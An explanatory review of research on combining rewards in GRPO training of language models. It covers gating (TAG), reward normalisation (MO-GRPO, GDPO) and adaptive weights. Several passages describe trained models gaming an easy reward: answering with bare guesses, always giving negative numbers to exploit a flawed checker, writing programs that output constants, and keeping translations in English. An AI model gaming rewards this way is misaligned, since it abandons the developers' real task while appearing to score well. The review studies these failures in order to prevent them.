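where λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much brevity counts. With λ = 1, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer of any length earns 0. In the worked example guessing now averages 0.10, while solving averages 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505.

Under this rule, GRPO drives the probability of solving towards 1 (Theorem 2). This holds for any positive λ and any starting policy that gives every action some probability, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. A short wrong answer now has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage can never be positive, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign. The rest of the proof repeats that of Theorem 1 with guessing and solving exchanged. Under a plain sum with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing took 10,235 updates to dominate. From the same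 starting policy, the probability of solving reaches 99% under the gate after 395 updates.

Withholding reward from short wrong answers is not enough to make training favor solving over guessing. A rule that rewards only answers that are both short and correct withholds it too, but guessing and solving earn both rewards equally often in this model. If η is 0, no response earns anything under that rule, and the policy learns nothing. The gate avoids this by still rewarding long correct answers.

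Theorem 2 also assumes that the developer has gated the right reward. If correctness counted only when the answer was short, training would again favor guessing.

The theorem does not show whether the gate makes correct answers shorter, because it assumes a fixed probability η that solving earns the brevity reward. Setting λ to 0, which removes brevity from the total, leads to the same final policy, so within this model a gate is no better than training on correctness alone. Its advantage has to come from the policy learning to solve problems in fewer words, which the model leaves out.

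### Which results survive weaker assumptions

The auxiliary reward only has to be easier to earn than the primary one, not certain. Suppose guessing earns the auxiliary reward with probability q in the cases where the response doesn't earn both rewards. The factor 1 − ρ in the lead then becomes q − ρ, so under a symmetric rule guessing wins if q is above ρ and solving wins if it is below.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reached a matching result for a checker that makes mistakes. The outcome depends on the share of right solutions the checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. Right solutions take over if this difference is positive, and wrong ones do if it is negative. When η = 0, ρ corresponds to the first share and q to the second. They tested the rule by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while adding artificial errors to the checker.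 Accuracy on held-out problems improved when the difference was positive and declined when it was negative. This supports the rule in a real language model, but the added errors were random, and a policy can't learn to exploit random errors the way it can learn to keep its answers short.

If every answer in a group is wrong, the brevity reward's weight cancels out even when that reward is graded instead of only 0 or 1. Its scale cancels too, so the reward ranks the answers by length at full strength. Partial credit for the primary task would help, because wrong answers would no longer all earn the same primary reward and the weight would count again. Neither theorem covers graded rewards, and Li and colleagues list this among their limitations.

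Both theorems describe the average update, but real training samples a few responses at a time, so a run can differ from the average by chance. Li and colleagues ran 300 simulations with sampled groups, starting with guessing somewhat more common than solving, and guessing won every time. The median GRPO run took 2,433 updates to reach 90%, close to the 2,416 predicted from the average update. However, they ran these simulations only for η = 0 and ρ = 1, where neither action has an advantage and the initially more common one should win, so the results don't show whether guessing overtakes a policy that mostly solves.

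*Small steps no more* (2025) shows that plain policy-gradient training still converges to the highest-reward action when it learns from sampled actions, but that some normalised variants can settle on a worse action before trying the others enough. GRPO normalises differently, so this result doesn't refute either theorem, but it does mean that "from any starting policy" may not hold for every individual run. A shortcut also can't take over if it is so rare that the policy never samples it.

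Holding η fixed also makes the takeover look more permanent than it may be. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that once an auxiliary reward is the same for every response, it drops out of GRPO's advantage and only the primary reward counts. A policy that always answers briefly would then learn from correctness again and might improve within the length limit. It can't improve in the two-reward model, because the probability that a guess is right stays at η. Even in a real model, recovery would be difficult on problems that need a long solution, since the first long attempt in a group would lose the brevity reward.

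The claim "regardless of the starting policy" depends most on the assumption about the KL penalty. With the penalty, the best policy is the starting one reweighted by exp(reward / β), so it always depends on the starting policy and never makes any action certain. With average rewards of 1.10 for guessing and 1.01 for solving, and the same start of 5% guessing and 45% solving, the best policy guesses 21% of the time at β = 0.1, 51% at β = 0.04 and more than 99% at β = 0.01. These values don't apply to GRPO, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes their scale. But Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed that GRPO with a KL penalty and a 0-or-1 reward also settles at a success rate that depends on the initial rate and on β.

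A strong enough penalty can therefore stop the auxiliary reward from taking over, but it also limits learning on the primary task. Li and colleagues tried two penalty strengths when training on a plain sum of the rewards. At β = 0.01 the auxiliary reward still took over, and at β = 1 the models barely improved on their starting accuracy. They did not test values in between, where the formula suggests a useful compromise might exist.

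## Brevity and speed bonuses beside a correctness check

Li and colleagues also trained language models to test whether an easy reward dominates training, as their theorems predict. In each experiment, they combined a correctness reward with an auxiliary reward that was easier to earn, and compared several aggregation rules using the same model, data and training budget.

The main experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The mathematics problems were a hard subset of Big-Math, a public collection. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) had selected them for a study of cheating, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, based on how often an older model, Llama3-8B, solved each problem in 64 attempts. The subset has 24,379 training problems and 1,498 test problems. For programming, Li and colleagues prepared 3,741 training problems and 185 test problems. Each has one test with a large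 input, on which a human-written solution takes at least 10 milliseconds.

They tried four auxiliary rewards, each paired with correctness:

- *Correct and brief* rewards any response shorter than 200 tokens.
- *Correct and negative* rewards any final answer below zero, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.
- *Correct and fast* rewards a program that takes less than 60 milliseconds on its slowest test.
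- *Correct and no-op* rewards a program that finishes within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed. ("No-op" is programmers' jargon for an instruction that does nothing.)

A developer might want brevity or speed, but the other two rewards imitate a flaw in a checker. That checker, used by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, accepted any negative number as well as the right answer, and Li and colleagues turned the flaw into a separate reward.

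The main measure is pass@4, the share of test problems a model solves in at least one of four attempts. The gate is the one from the previous section, with λ = 1. Li and colleagues call their method *Trust-Anchored Gating* (TAG).

### The brevity bonus

The table gives pass@4 after 500 training steps, with the average response length of the 4B model under the brevity reward.

| Training reward | Brief, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Tokens, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
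|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Credit only for earning both | 0.142 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian version | 0.140 | 0.222 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 9 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
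| Plain sum with Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 0.212 | 9 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Gate (TAG) | 0.453 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the 4B model ended up writing nine tokens per response under every rule except the gate, and solved about a third as many problems as it did after training on correctness alone. Normalising each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, made no difference. The gated model kept most of the accuracy of the correctness-only model, with responses 44% shorter.

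The 4B model's score of 0.220 under the plain sum is still higher than its 0.076 before training. Li and colleagues call a run *collapsed* when the auxiliary behaviour takes over and accuracy falls far below that of correctness-only training, even if the model ends no worse than it started. When negative answers were rewarded, however, most rules left both models worse than before training.

The low starting scores are partly due to a 512-token limit on responses to the mathematics problems. The untrained 4B model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so it must often have run out of space before it gave an answer. Li and colleagues measured this effect on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any training, that model solved 5% of the problems when a 512-token limit cut off 92% of its responses, and 68% when the limit was 8,192 tokens. Much of what the small models learned from the correctness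 reward may therefore have been to finish within the limit.

### What the collapsed models wrote

One test problem asks for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21. The 1.7B model trained on correctness alone worked through it in 205 tokens and got the right answer, 4. The version trained on the plain sum wrote only eight tokens, the template for a final answer filled in with the wrong answer, 1. The gated version replaced 46 with its remainder, 4, reduced the exponent using Euler's theorem, and got the right answer in fewer than 200 tokens.

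The 4B model trained on the plain sum made bare guesses, yet it answered 20.7% of the problems correctly in a single attempt. It probably works out some easy answers without writing down any steps, since a random number would rarely be right, although Li and colleagues describe the result as chance. Allowing four attempts raised the score only to 22.0%, which suggests that the model makes nearly the same guess each time.

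The brevity reward is the same for nine tokens as for 199, so a model whose responses are all short could still learn to reason within the limit. The small Qwen models didn't, presumably because they had almost stopped writing any reasoning for training to reinforce.

When negative answers earned the reward, the 1.7B model trained on the plain sum of the rewards wrote a sentence of pseudo-reasoning and then gave a negative number. Almost all of its answers were negative by the end of training.

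### Fixed weights

With reward weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, the 4B model scored 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached with correctness alone. The 1.7B model scored only 0.040 with the same weights. Li and colleagues then trained the 1.7B model with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers. Smaller weights delayed the shift to negative answers, but at every weight the model ended up giving them nearly 100% of the time and was right on only 2% to 3% of single attempts, compared with 31% after correctness-only training.

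The previous section's theory may explain this. GRPO cancels a small weight in groups that contain no correct answer, and the 4B model may have learned to solve problems quickly enough to make such groups rare. Rubric Dropout, which ignores the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups, also worked on the 4B model and failed on the 1.7B model. But when only responses that earned both rewards received credit, the 4B model collapsed and the 1.7B model kept most of its accuracy. The tables give one result per setting, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

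The 4B model might also have collapsed later. When Li and colleagues trained the 30B model on the plain sum with negative answers rewarded, its accuracy stayed within about 2% of the correctness-only level for most of the run, then fell to 0.044. Stopping that run early would have made the sum look safe.

### The speed bonus

Summing the rewards also led to collapse on programming problems. This table gives pass@4.

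| Training reward | Fast, 1.7B | No-op, 1.7B | Fast, 4B | No-op, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Plain sum | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.016 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| Gate (TAG) | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

The models trained with the plain sum or MO-GRPO all scored below the untrained ones. In the examples Li and colleagues print, the program outputs a constant without reading its input. Under the gate, one program became legitimately faster by replacing a nested loop with a single pass that keeps running totals. The gate's apparent gain in accuracy on the 1.7B model, from 0.325 to 0.355, is too small to mean much with only 185 test problems.

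The speed reward is especially easy to exploit because the judge ran the large-input test last, and only on programs that had passed every earlier test. A program that failed a small test therefore skipped the slow one and had a short recorded time. This probably explains why programs from the untrained 1.7B model averaged 137 milliseconds, while those from the much more accurate correctness-only model averaged 359. It would also explain why 64% of the untrained model's programs finished within 3 milliseconds. The speed reward therefore partly rewarded failing early. The gate removes this incentive by giving the speed reward only to programs that have passed every test, including the large one.

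The same flaw makes the average running times hard to interpret, because they include wrong programs. Programs from the gated 4B model averaged 434 milliseconds, compared with 486 for the one trained on correctness alone. A better measure is the share of programs that are both correct and faster than the human solution. The gate increased this share from 16.4% to 21.5% on the 4B model but hardly changed it on the 1.7B model.

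The 4B model trained on the plain sum scored 20.1% on that measure, producing nearly as many fast correct programs as the gated model, but it solved far fewer problems overall. That might not matter much to a developer with no use for slow programs. For most developers, though, a slow correct program is much better than a fast wrong one, so for them this was reward hacking.

### Larger models and other problems

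The damage is clearest in two of Meta's Llama models, because they could already solve most of their problems before training. On the easier problems Li and colleagues gave them, Llama-3.2-3B started with a pass@4 of 0.811 and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.873. Training on the plain sum with negative answers rewarded reduced these scores to 0.081 and 0.075. Training with the gate instead gave 0.935 and 0.936, about the same as training on correctness alone.

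Brevity gave less clear-cut results on Llama. The threshold was 128 tokens, and correctness-only training reached 76.6% single-attempt accuracy on both models. Training with the gate reached 65.7% on the 3B model and 62.7% on the 8B model. The 3B model collapsed under the plain sum, but the 8B model learned to reason within 128 tokens and kept 55% to 62% accuracy. On the 8B model, accuracy with the gate was therefore 14 percentage points lower than with correctness alone and at most eight points higher than with the sum.

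The 30B model, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity threshold of 512, partly recovered from its collapse. Under the plain sum, its median response fell from 586 tokens to nine early in training, then grew again and fluctuated for the rest of the run. Its final accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 66.3% under the gate and 70.8% for correctness alone. Theorem 1 doesn't allow for such a recovery. The model probably learned to reason within the length limit, as the 8B Llama model did.

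Accuracy alone may not reveal a collapse. Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on the hard problems, where its accuracy started at about 6%. Correctness-only training raised it to 20.1%. The plain sum raised it to 17.2%, only 2.9 points lower, but the median response was eight tokens long, so the model had stopped working on the problems. The gate reached 17.9%, hardly better than the sum.

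### Choosing the reward that controls the gate

TAG can handle more than one auxiliary reward. With two of them the total is

anchor × (1 + λ₁ × first auxiliary + λ₂ × second auxiliary) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂),

where the *anchor* is the reward that controls the gate, here correctness. If both λs are 1, a correct answer earns 1/3 with neither auxiliary reward, 2/3 with one and 1 with both. Li and colleagues tested the method with brevity and negative answers rewarded together. Under a plain sum, all of the 4B model's answers became short, then all of them became negative, and accuracy fell to 1.8%. With the gate, 66% of its answers were short, only 4% were negative and accuracy was 45.2%. Correctness alone gave 50.3%.

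TAG includes a procedure, which Li and colleagues call *anchor election*, for choosing the anchor without being told which reward matters most:

1. Train a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone, for 300 steps with small batches.
2. Let each copy write responses to 256 test prompts.
3. For every token, take the logarithm of its probability under the copy divided by its probability under the original model. The average over all tokens is the copy's *drift*.
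4. Make the reward with the smallest drift the anchor, discard the copies and start the main training from the original model.

The procedure relies on shortcuts usually producing responses very unlike the original model's. After training on brevity alone, the 1.7B copy had a drift of 3.47, meaning it typically assigned its tokens about 32 times the probability that the original model did. After training on correctness alone, the drift was 0.29, or about 1.3 times the probability. Correctness had the smaller drift in all eight comparisons on the two small Qwen models, by factors between 2.8 and 23, so the procedure chose it every time.

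The procedure's choice depends on how one measures drift. It would have picked brevity for the 4B model if drift had been measured on responses from the original model instead of the copies, because the original almost never writes a bare guess. It would probably have picked brevity for both models if drift had been summed over the tokens in each response instead of averaged. A brevity-trained copy may write only nine tokens, which at 3.47 each total about 31 per response. A correctness-trained copy drifts by only 0.29 per token, but its responses can run to hundreds of tokens, and its total exceeds 31 once they pass 108.

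Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift also doesn't guarantee that a reward is worth pursuing. Suppose one reward is for answering in English, and every response is already in English. All advantages are then zero, the copy never changes, and the procedure makes this useless reward the anchor. In these experiments, everyone knew that correctness was the main task. A developer who knows the main task can use the gate without running a procedure to choose the anchor.

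### What the gate costs

Short wrong answers earn no credit under the gate, yet they made up 39% of the 1.7B model's responses after training with it, compared with 7% after correctness-only training. For the 4B model, the share rose from 8% to 37%.

Short wrong answers aren't reward hacking here, because they earn the model no extra reward. On the 1.7B model, they mostly replaced long wrong answers, which fell from 62% to 33% of responses. The model seems to have learned to be brief on problems it could solve, then applied this to all problems. Short wrong answers save computing time, but a model that stops early may miss problems it could have solved by continuing. The 4B model's single-attempt accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.8%, while the share of its correct answers that were short rose from 23% to 76%.

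Lowering λ doesn't seem to recover the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model, and accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, below the 31.0% for correctness alone. No value led to collapse, so λ needs little tuning, but adjusting it also gives little control over how much accuracy is lost.

Part of the loss may come from an effect described in *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on another group of models trained with a gated length reward. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, four are right and short, two are right and long, and two are wrong. Under the gate with λ = 1, the average reward is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.625. A long right answer earns only 0.5, so training makes it less probable. This happens whenever p > 1 / (1 + q), where p is the share of responses that are right and q is the share of right responses that are short. For the gated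 4B model, q was about 0.76 overall, so long right answers would lose probability on problems that it solves more than about 57% of the time. Theorem 2 allows this negative advantage, although it rules out a positive one for short wrong answers.

### Whether constraints got a fair trial

Li and colleagues report that constrained training collapsed along with the sums, but the constraint they used does little to protect correctness. Their Lagrangian version multiplies the auxiliary reward by a weight ν (nu) and adds it to the correctness reward. After each batch it updates the weight:

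new ν = max(0, ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − share of responses that earned the auxiliary reward)).

The weight on the auxiliary reward starts at 0.5 and grows until at least half the responses earn that reward. This rule sets a minimum for brevity but not for correctness. The target makes even less sense when the reward is for negative answers, because only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a model that gives negative answers half the time must get many problems wrong.

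If every response is short, ν falls by 0.025 per batch and reaches its minimum of zero within about twenty steps. From then on the model trains on correctness alone, and because ν cannot go negative, nothing discourages excessive brevity. The Qwen models still ended at nine tokens per response, probably because they had stopped producing longer attempts by the time the auxiliary reward lost its weight. Removing a bad reward after a collapse may therefore not reverse the collapse.

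Li and colleagues adapted a method that Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed for a different purpose, weighting several reward models, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. The original constraints set a maximum for each reward model's score, to stop training from pushing it past the point where it is still useful. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the weights could range from −1 to 1. A negative weight would have penalised brevity once too many responses were short, which the version in this comparison cannot do.

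These results are therefore weak evidence about constraints in general. A fairer test would maximise brevity while requiring a minimum level of correctness, or cap the share of short responses. Even Li and colleagues' version kept accuracy above 60% on both Llama models with the brevity reward, close to the gate's results.

### How far the evidence reaches

The collapse under a plain sum is probably not an accident of one run. As a check, Li and colleagues included a "soft AND" rule, which is mathematically equivalent to the plain sum under GRPO when rewards are 0 or 1. On the two small Qwen models, its final accuracies were all within one percentage point of the sum's.

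It is less clear how often real training resembles these experiments. Li and colleagues designed the auxiliary rewards themselves and made them all-or-nothing, so a response of 201 tokens earns nothing for brevity. No developer would add either of the flawed-checker rewards on purpose. DeepSeek added its language-consistency reward to the others at full weight, and that reward did not dominate training, perhaps because a model can easily answer correctly in one language. Most of the models in the study are also far smaller than the ones companies release.

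Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply yet. Counting length only for correct answers is an older idea than TAG. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a version that Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025. Li and colleagues didn't compare TAG with any earlier gate of this kind, so their results are better evidence for gating in general than for TAG.

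Other teams have found similar problems with rewards that ignore correctness. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that recommends search queries to users, found that a fixed length penalty was unstable without a quality gate. Under continued pressure to be brief, the model stopped reasoning before it had learned to write well-founded queries without doing so. *What Broke & Why* reports that a gate fixed the same kind of problem in a search agent, though this is a practitioners' account, not a controlled comparison.

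The closest independent test is *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which trained a model using GRPO with a brevity bonus for correct answers and varied an additional penalty on the length of wrong ones. This penalty makes a short wrong answer score higher than a long wrong one. Training collapsed at all three penalty weights tested, the smallest of which was 0.01. Without the penalty, the first of two runs was still 84.4% accurate at step 1,200 while using 59% fewer tokens.

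## Normalising rewards and adapting their weights

In the brevity experiments, the auxiliary reward dominated because it was easier to earn. A reward can also dominate a sum because its scores vary more than those of the others. Researchers have tried two related remedies, rescaling every reward to the same spread before adding them and changing the weights during training.

### A translation model that stopped writing Japanese

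In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into easy Japanese. They added two rewards: BLEURT, a learned score for translation quality, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read.

Llama-3.2-3B, trained with GRPO on the sum of its rewards, learned to answer in English. Given a sentence about how technology has changed people's lives, it wrote a simpler English version. This output scored 0.99 for readability because jReadability gives lower scores to texts with difficult Japanese words, and the output contained none. On the test set, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

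Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, found a subtler version of the exploit in Sarashina, a Japanese model. For one test sentence, the trained model wrote a good translation and then added a garbled copy of it in Latin letters. Another model produced the same translation without the copy. Adding the copy raised readability from 0.74 to 1.0 and lowered BLEURT from 0.83 to 0.72, so the sum rose from 1.57 to 1.72.

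### Why the reward with the larger spread dominates

A reward that is nearly the same for every response hardly affects how far each total lies from the group average, however important that reward is. In the table's invented scores for four translations, readability has a standard deviation of 0.127, more than twice BLEURT's 0.059.

| Translation | BLEURT | Readability | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage if each reward is standardised first |
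|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.32 | −1.06 | +0.01 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.43 | +0.40 | +0.51 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.34 | −0.79 | −0.56 |
| D | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.51 | +1.45 | +0.05 |

Under the plain sum, training pushes D, the worst translation, up the most and A, the best, down the most.

Ichihara and colleagues prove a general version of this for very large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

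that reward's standard deviation / the standard deviation of the sum.

With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first reward.

### MO-GRPO

MO-GRPO standardises each reward first, which gives the advantages in the last column of the table. Translation B, which does fairly well on both rewards, is now reinforced most strongly. In theory, if K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, regardless of the rewards' original spreads. For two rewards, this is 0.71. Two rewards always have equal correlations with the advantage, even if they are correlated with each other, but three or more correlated rewards may not.

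The table gives the English–Japanese results. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's, judging accuracy and readability together.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina | GRPO on the sum | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0 |
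| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8 |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen | GRPO on the sum | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0 |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8 |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |

MO-GRPO did best on every model. Sarashina reached 0.70 on BLEURT when trained on BLEURT alone, so adding readability lowered BLEURT very little. But the judge rated only Llama worse than before training. For Sarashina, the gain in readability seems to have outweighed the loss in BLEURT in the judge's ratings. The 88.8% for Qwen is odd, because neither reward changed by more than 0.01. Either the translations improved in a way that neither reward measures, or the judge's ratings reflect something other than quality.

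In English–Chinese translation, the readability score had the same flaw, and 68.7% of Llama's outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the untrained model and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the score by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language, which cut the share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. After the repair, the judge preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%, while MO-GRPO's figure rose only from 71.7% to 74.0%. In this case, repairing the faulty reward helped about as much as normalising it. The repair mitigated the hacking rather than relocating it, since translations improved on a measure that neither version had trained on.

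Normalising can also stop a model from learning much. When two rewards rank the responses in nearly opposite orders, their standardised values almost cancel. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions, using a reward model that favours long answers and a second reward for staying close to a reference length. Training with MO-GRPO left both scores about where they had started. The researchers consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, which is defensible, but it means a developer gains little from the training.

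### GDPO

Liu and colleagues' GDPO begins with the same step as MO-GRPO. It then standardises the summed advantages across all prompts in a batch so that they don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this second step, some runs failed to converge.

The argument for normalising each reward separately is that it avoids losing information, and this applies even when all the rewards have the same scale. For example, a group might contain two responses scored on two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, where the first response earns 0 on both.

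- If the second response earns one reward, the totals are (0, 1). The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71.
- If it earns both, the totals are (0, 2). The average is 1 and the standard deviation 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71.

These figures use the sample standard deviation; the population standard deviation would give −1 and +1 in both cases. Earning both rewards therefore gives a response no larger an advantage than earning one. With separate normalisation, each reward that only the second response earned adds 0.71 to its advantage, for a total of 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second.

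Normalising each reward separately doesn't distinguish a correct but long response from a short but wrong one, which is the distinction that matters most for reward hacking. In a group of two such responses, both get an advantage of zero under either method. The advantages are also zero in a group of three where two responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO separates these responses. The two sets of standardised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

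In larger groups, GDPO favours whichever reward is rarer. Suppose that, of eight responses, one is correct but long, six are short but wrong, and one earns neither reward. Normalising the plain sum of the rewards gives the correct response and the short ones the same advantage, +0.38. Normalising each reward separately gives the correct one +0.91 and the short ones +0.20. This helps when correctness is the rare reward, but it would help a shortcut just as much while the shortcut was still rare. In groups without a correct response, it gives no protection, because brevity alone still determines the advantages.

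### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues first tested tool calling, in which a model has to request the right external function with the right inputs. They rewarded correct requests and use of the required format. The table gives averages over five training runs, measured on a public benchmark.

| Model | Measure | Untrained (%) | GRPO on the sum (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
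| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |

GDPO improved both measures. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy with the smaller model, nearly as high as ordinary GRPO, but it never learned the format and scored 0% on it. The correctness reward in this task ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so this time the main task had the larger range.

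For mathematics, the auxiliary reward was for keeping responses within 4,000 tokens. The models were Qwen3-4B and two small models that DeepSeek derived from R1. This table gives accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the five tests, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained (%) | GRPO on the sum (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
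| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |

GDPO beat GRPO with summed rewards on all three models, but it never matched the untrained model's accuracy. On the easier tests the differences between the methods were smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead for the two larger models. With the 1.5B model, correctness fell under both methods during the first 100 or so steps, as the model learned to earn the full length reward. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO, while under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Normalising therefore made the loss of correctness smaller and less lasting, but the model still learned the easy length reward first.

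The programming experiments used a length reward that already depended on passing every test. Adding a third reward, for programs that run without crashing, affected the average share of tests passed.

| Test set | GRPO, two rewards (%) | GDPO, two rewards (%) | GRPO, three rewards (%) | GDPO, three rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
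| Codeforces | 68.1 | 71.2 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Taco | 45.1 | 48.4 | 44.4 | 45.1 |

With two rewards, GDPO led on all four sets. Adding a third lowered its pass rate on all four and removed most of its lead. GDPO still produced fewer crashing programs than GRPO, for example 2.5% against 3.9% on CodeContests. One plausible reason for the lower pass rate is that, under equal normalisation, a third reward cuts the main task's share of the advantage from a half to a third, and each further reward would reduce it again.

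Other teams' results for GDPO are mixed. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with the same 4,000-token limit. Almost every response met the limit, but average accuracy fell from 25.8% to 13.4% on the smaller model and from 33.3% to 14.7% on the larger. Their version without the second, batch-wide step reached 38.8% and 45.4%. This suggests that the batch-wide step caused the drop, although Liu and colleagues had found it stabilising. The implementation could also explain the discrepancy, as could the use of base models, which have only been trained to predict text.

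### Weights that change during training

Adaptive schemes differ in what they treat as a sign that a reward needs more weight.

Ichihara and Jinnai's method, AW-GRPO, cuts the weight of any reward that is rising quickly. It fits a trend to each reward's recent scores and multiplies the old weight by exp(−η × slope), where η sets how fast the weights react. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the translation task, BLEURT ended up with an average weight of 0.69. Over three training runs, BLEURT stayed at 0.66, the untrained model's score, while readability rose from 0.70 to 0.80. GPT-4o-mini preferred the method's translations to ordinary GRPO's 74.5% of the time.

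Ichihara and Jinnai also trained a model to write five advertising texts per prompt, with a reward for variety. Under ordinary GRPO, the model failed to produce five texts for any of the 500 test prompts, because it could get a high variety score with fewer. Under AW-GRPO, it failed on about four prompts. Adding a length check to the reward removed the failures under both methods, and after a keyword rule was also added, the two methods performed about equally. As in the Chinese translation task, closing the loophole made the choice of aggregation rule much less important.

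DVAO gives more weight to rewards with a higher standard deviation within the group, on the theory that variation is what a policy can learn from. This partly undoes the normalisation it starts from. The method standardises each reward by dividing by its standard deviation, then multiplies by the same standard deviation to set the weight. What remains is

DVAO advantage = (weighted sum − its group average) / (sum of each weight × that reward's standard deviation).

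The numerator is the same as in GRPO on a plain weighted sum, as a step in Jiang and colleagues' proof shows. DVAO therefore ranks the responses in a group the same way the plain sum does. The only difference is that it takes smaller steps on prompts where the rewards conflict. In the translation example, D would still get the strongest push, but at +0.59 instead of +1.45.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. For a reward worth 0 or 1, the coefficient is large when few responses earn the reward and small when most do. *DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the model is doing on each metric and raises the weights of those on which it does worse. The table shows how DVAO and SAW would treat a correctness reward and a brevity reward.

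| Responses that are correct | Responses that are short | DVAO's weight on correctness | SAW's weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

On hard problems, SAW gives more weight to correctness, while DVAO may give it less. But once the model gets most answers right, SAW shifts weight to brevity, and DRBO's rule presumably would too. Neither scheme sets weights according to which reward the developer cares about more, although SAW lets the developer multiply its weights by fixed priorities.

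The main results were these:

- DVAO reached 42.2% on mathematics with the 4B model, compared with 39.0% for the plain sum and 39.9% for training on correctness alone. With the 8B model it reached 47.5%, slightly above the sum's 46.3% but well below the 52.6% for correctness alone. At least 99.9% of its responses met the length limit on average.
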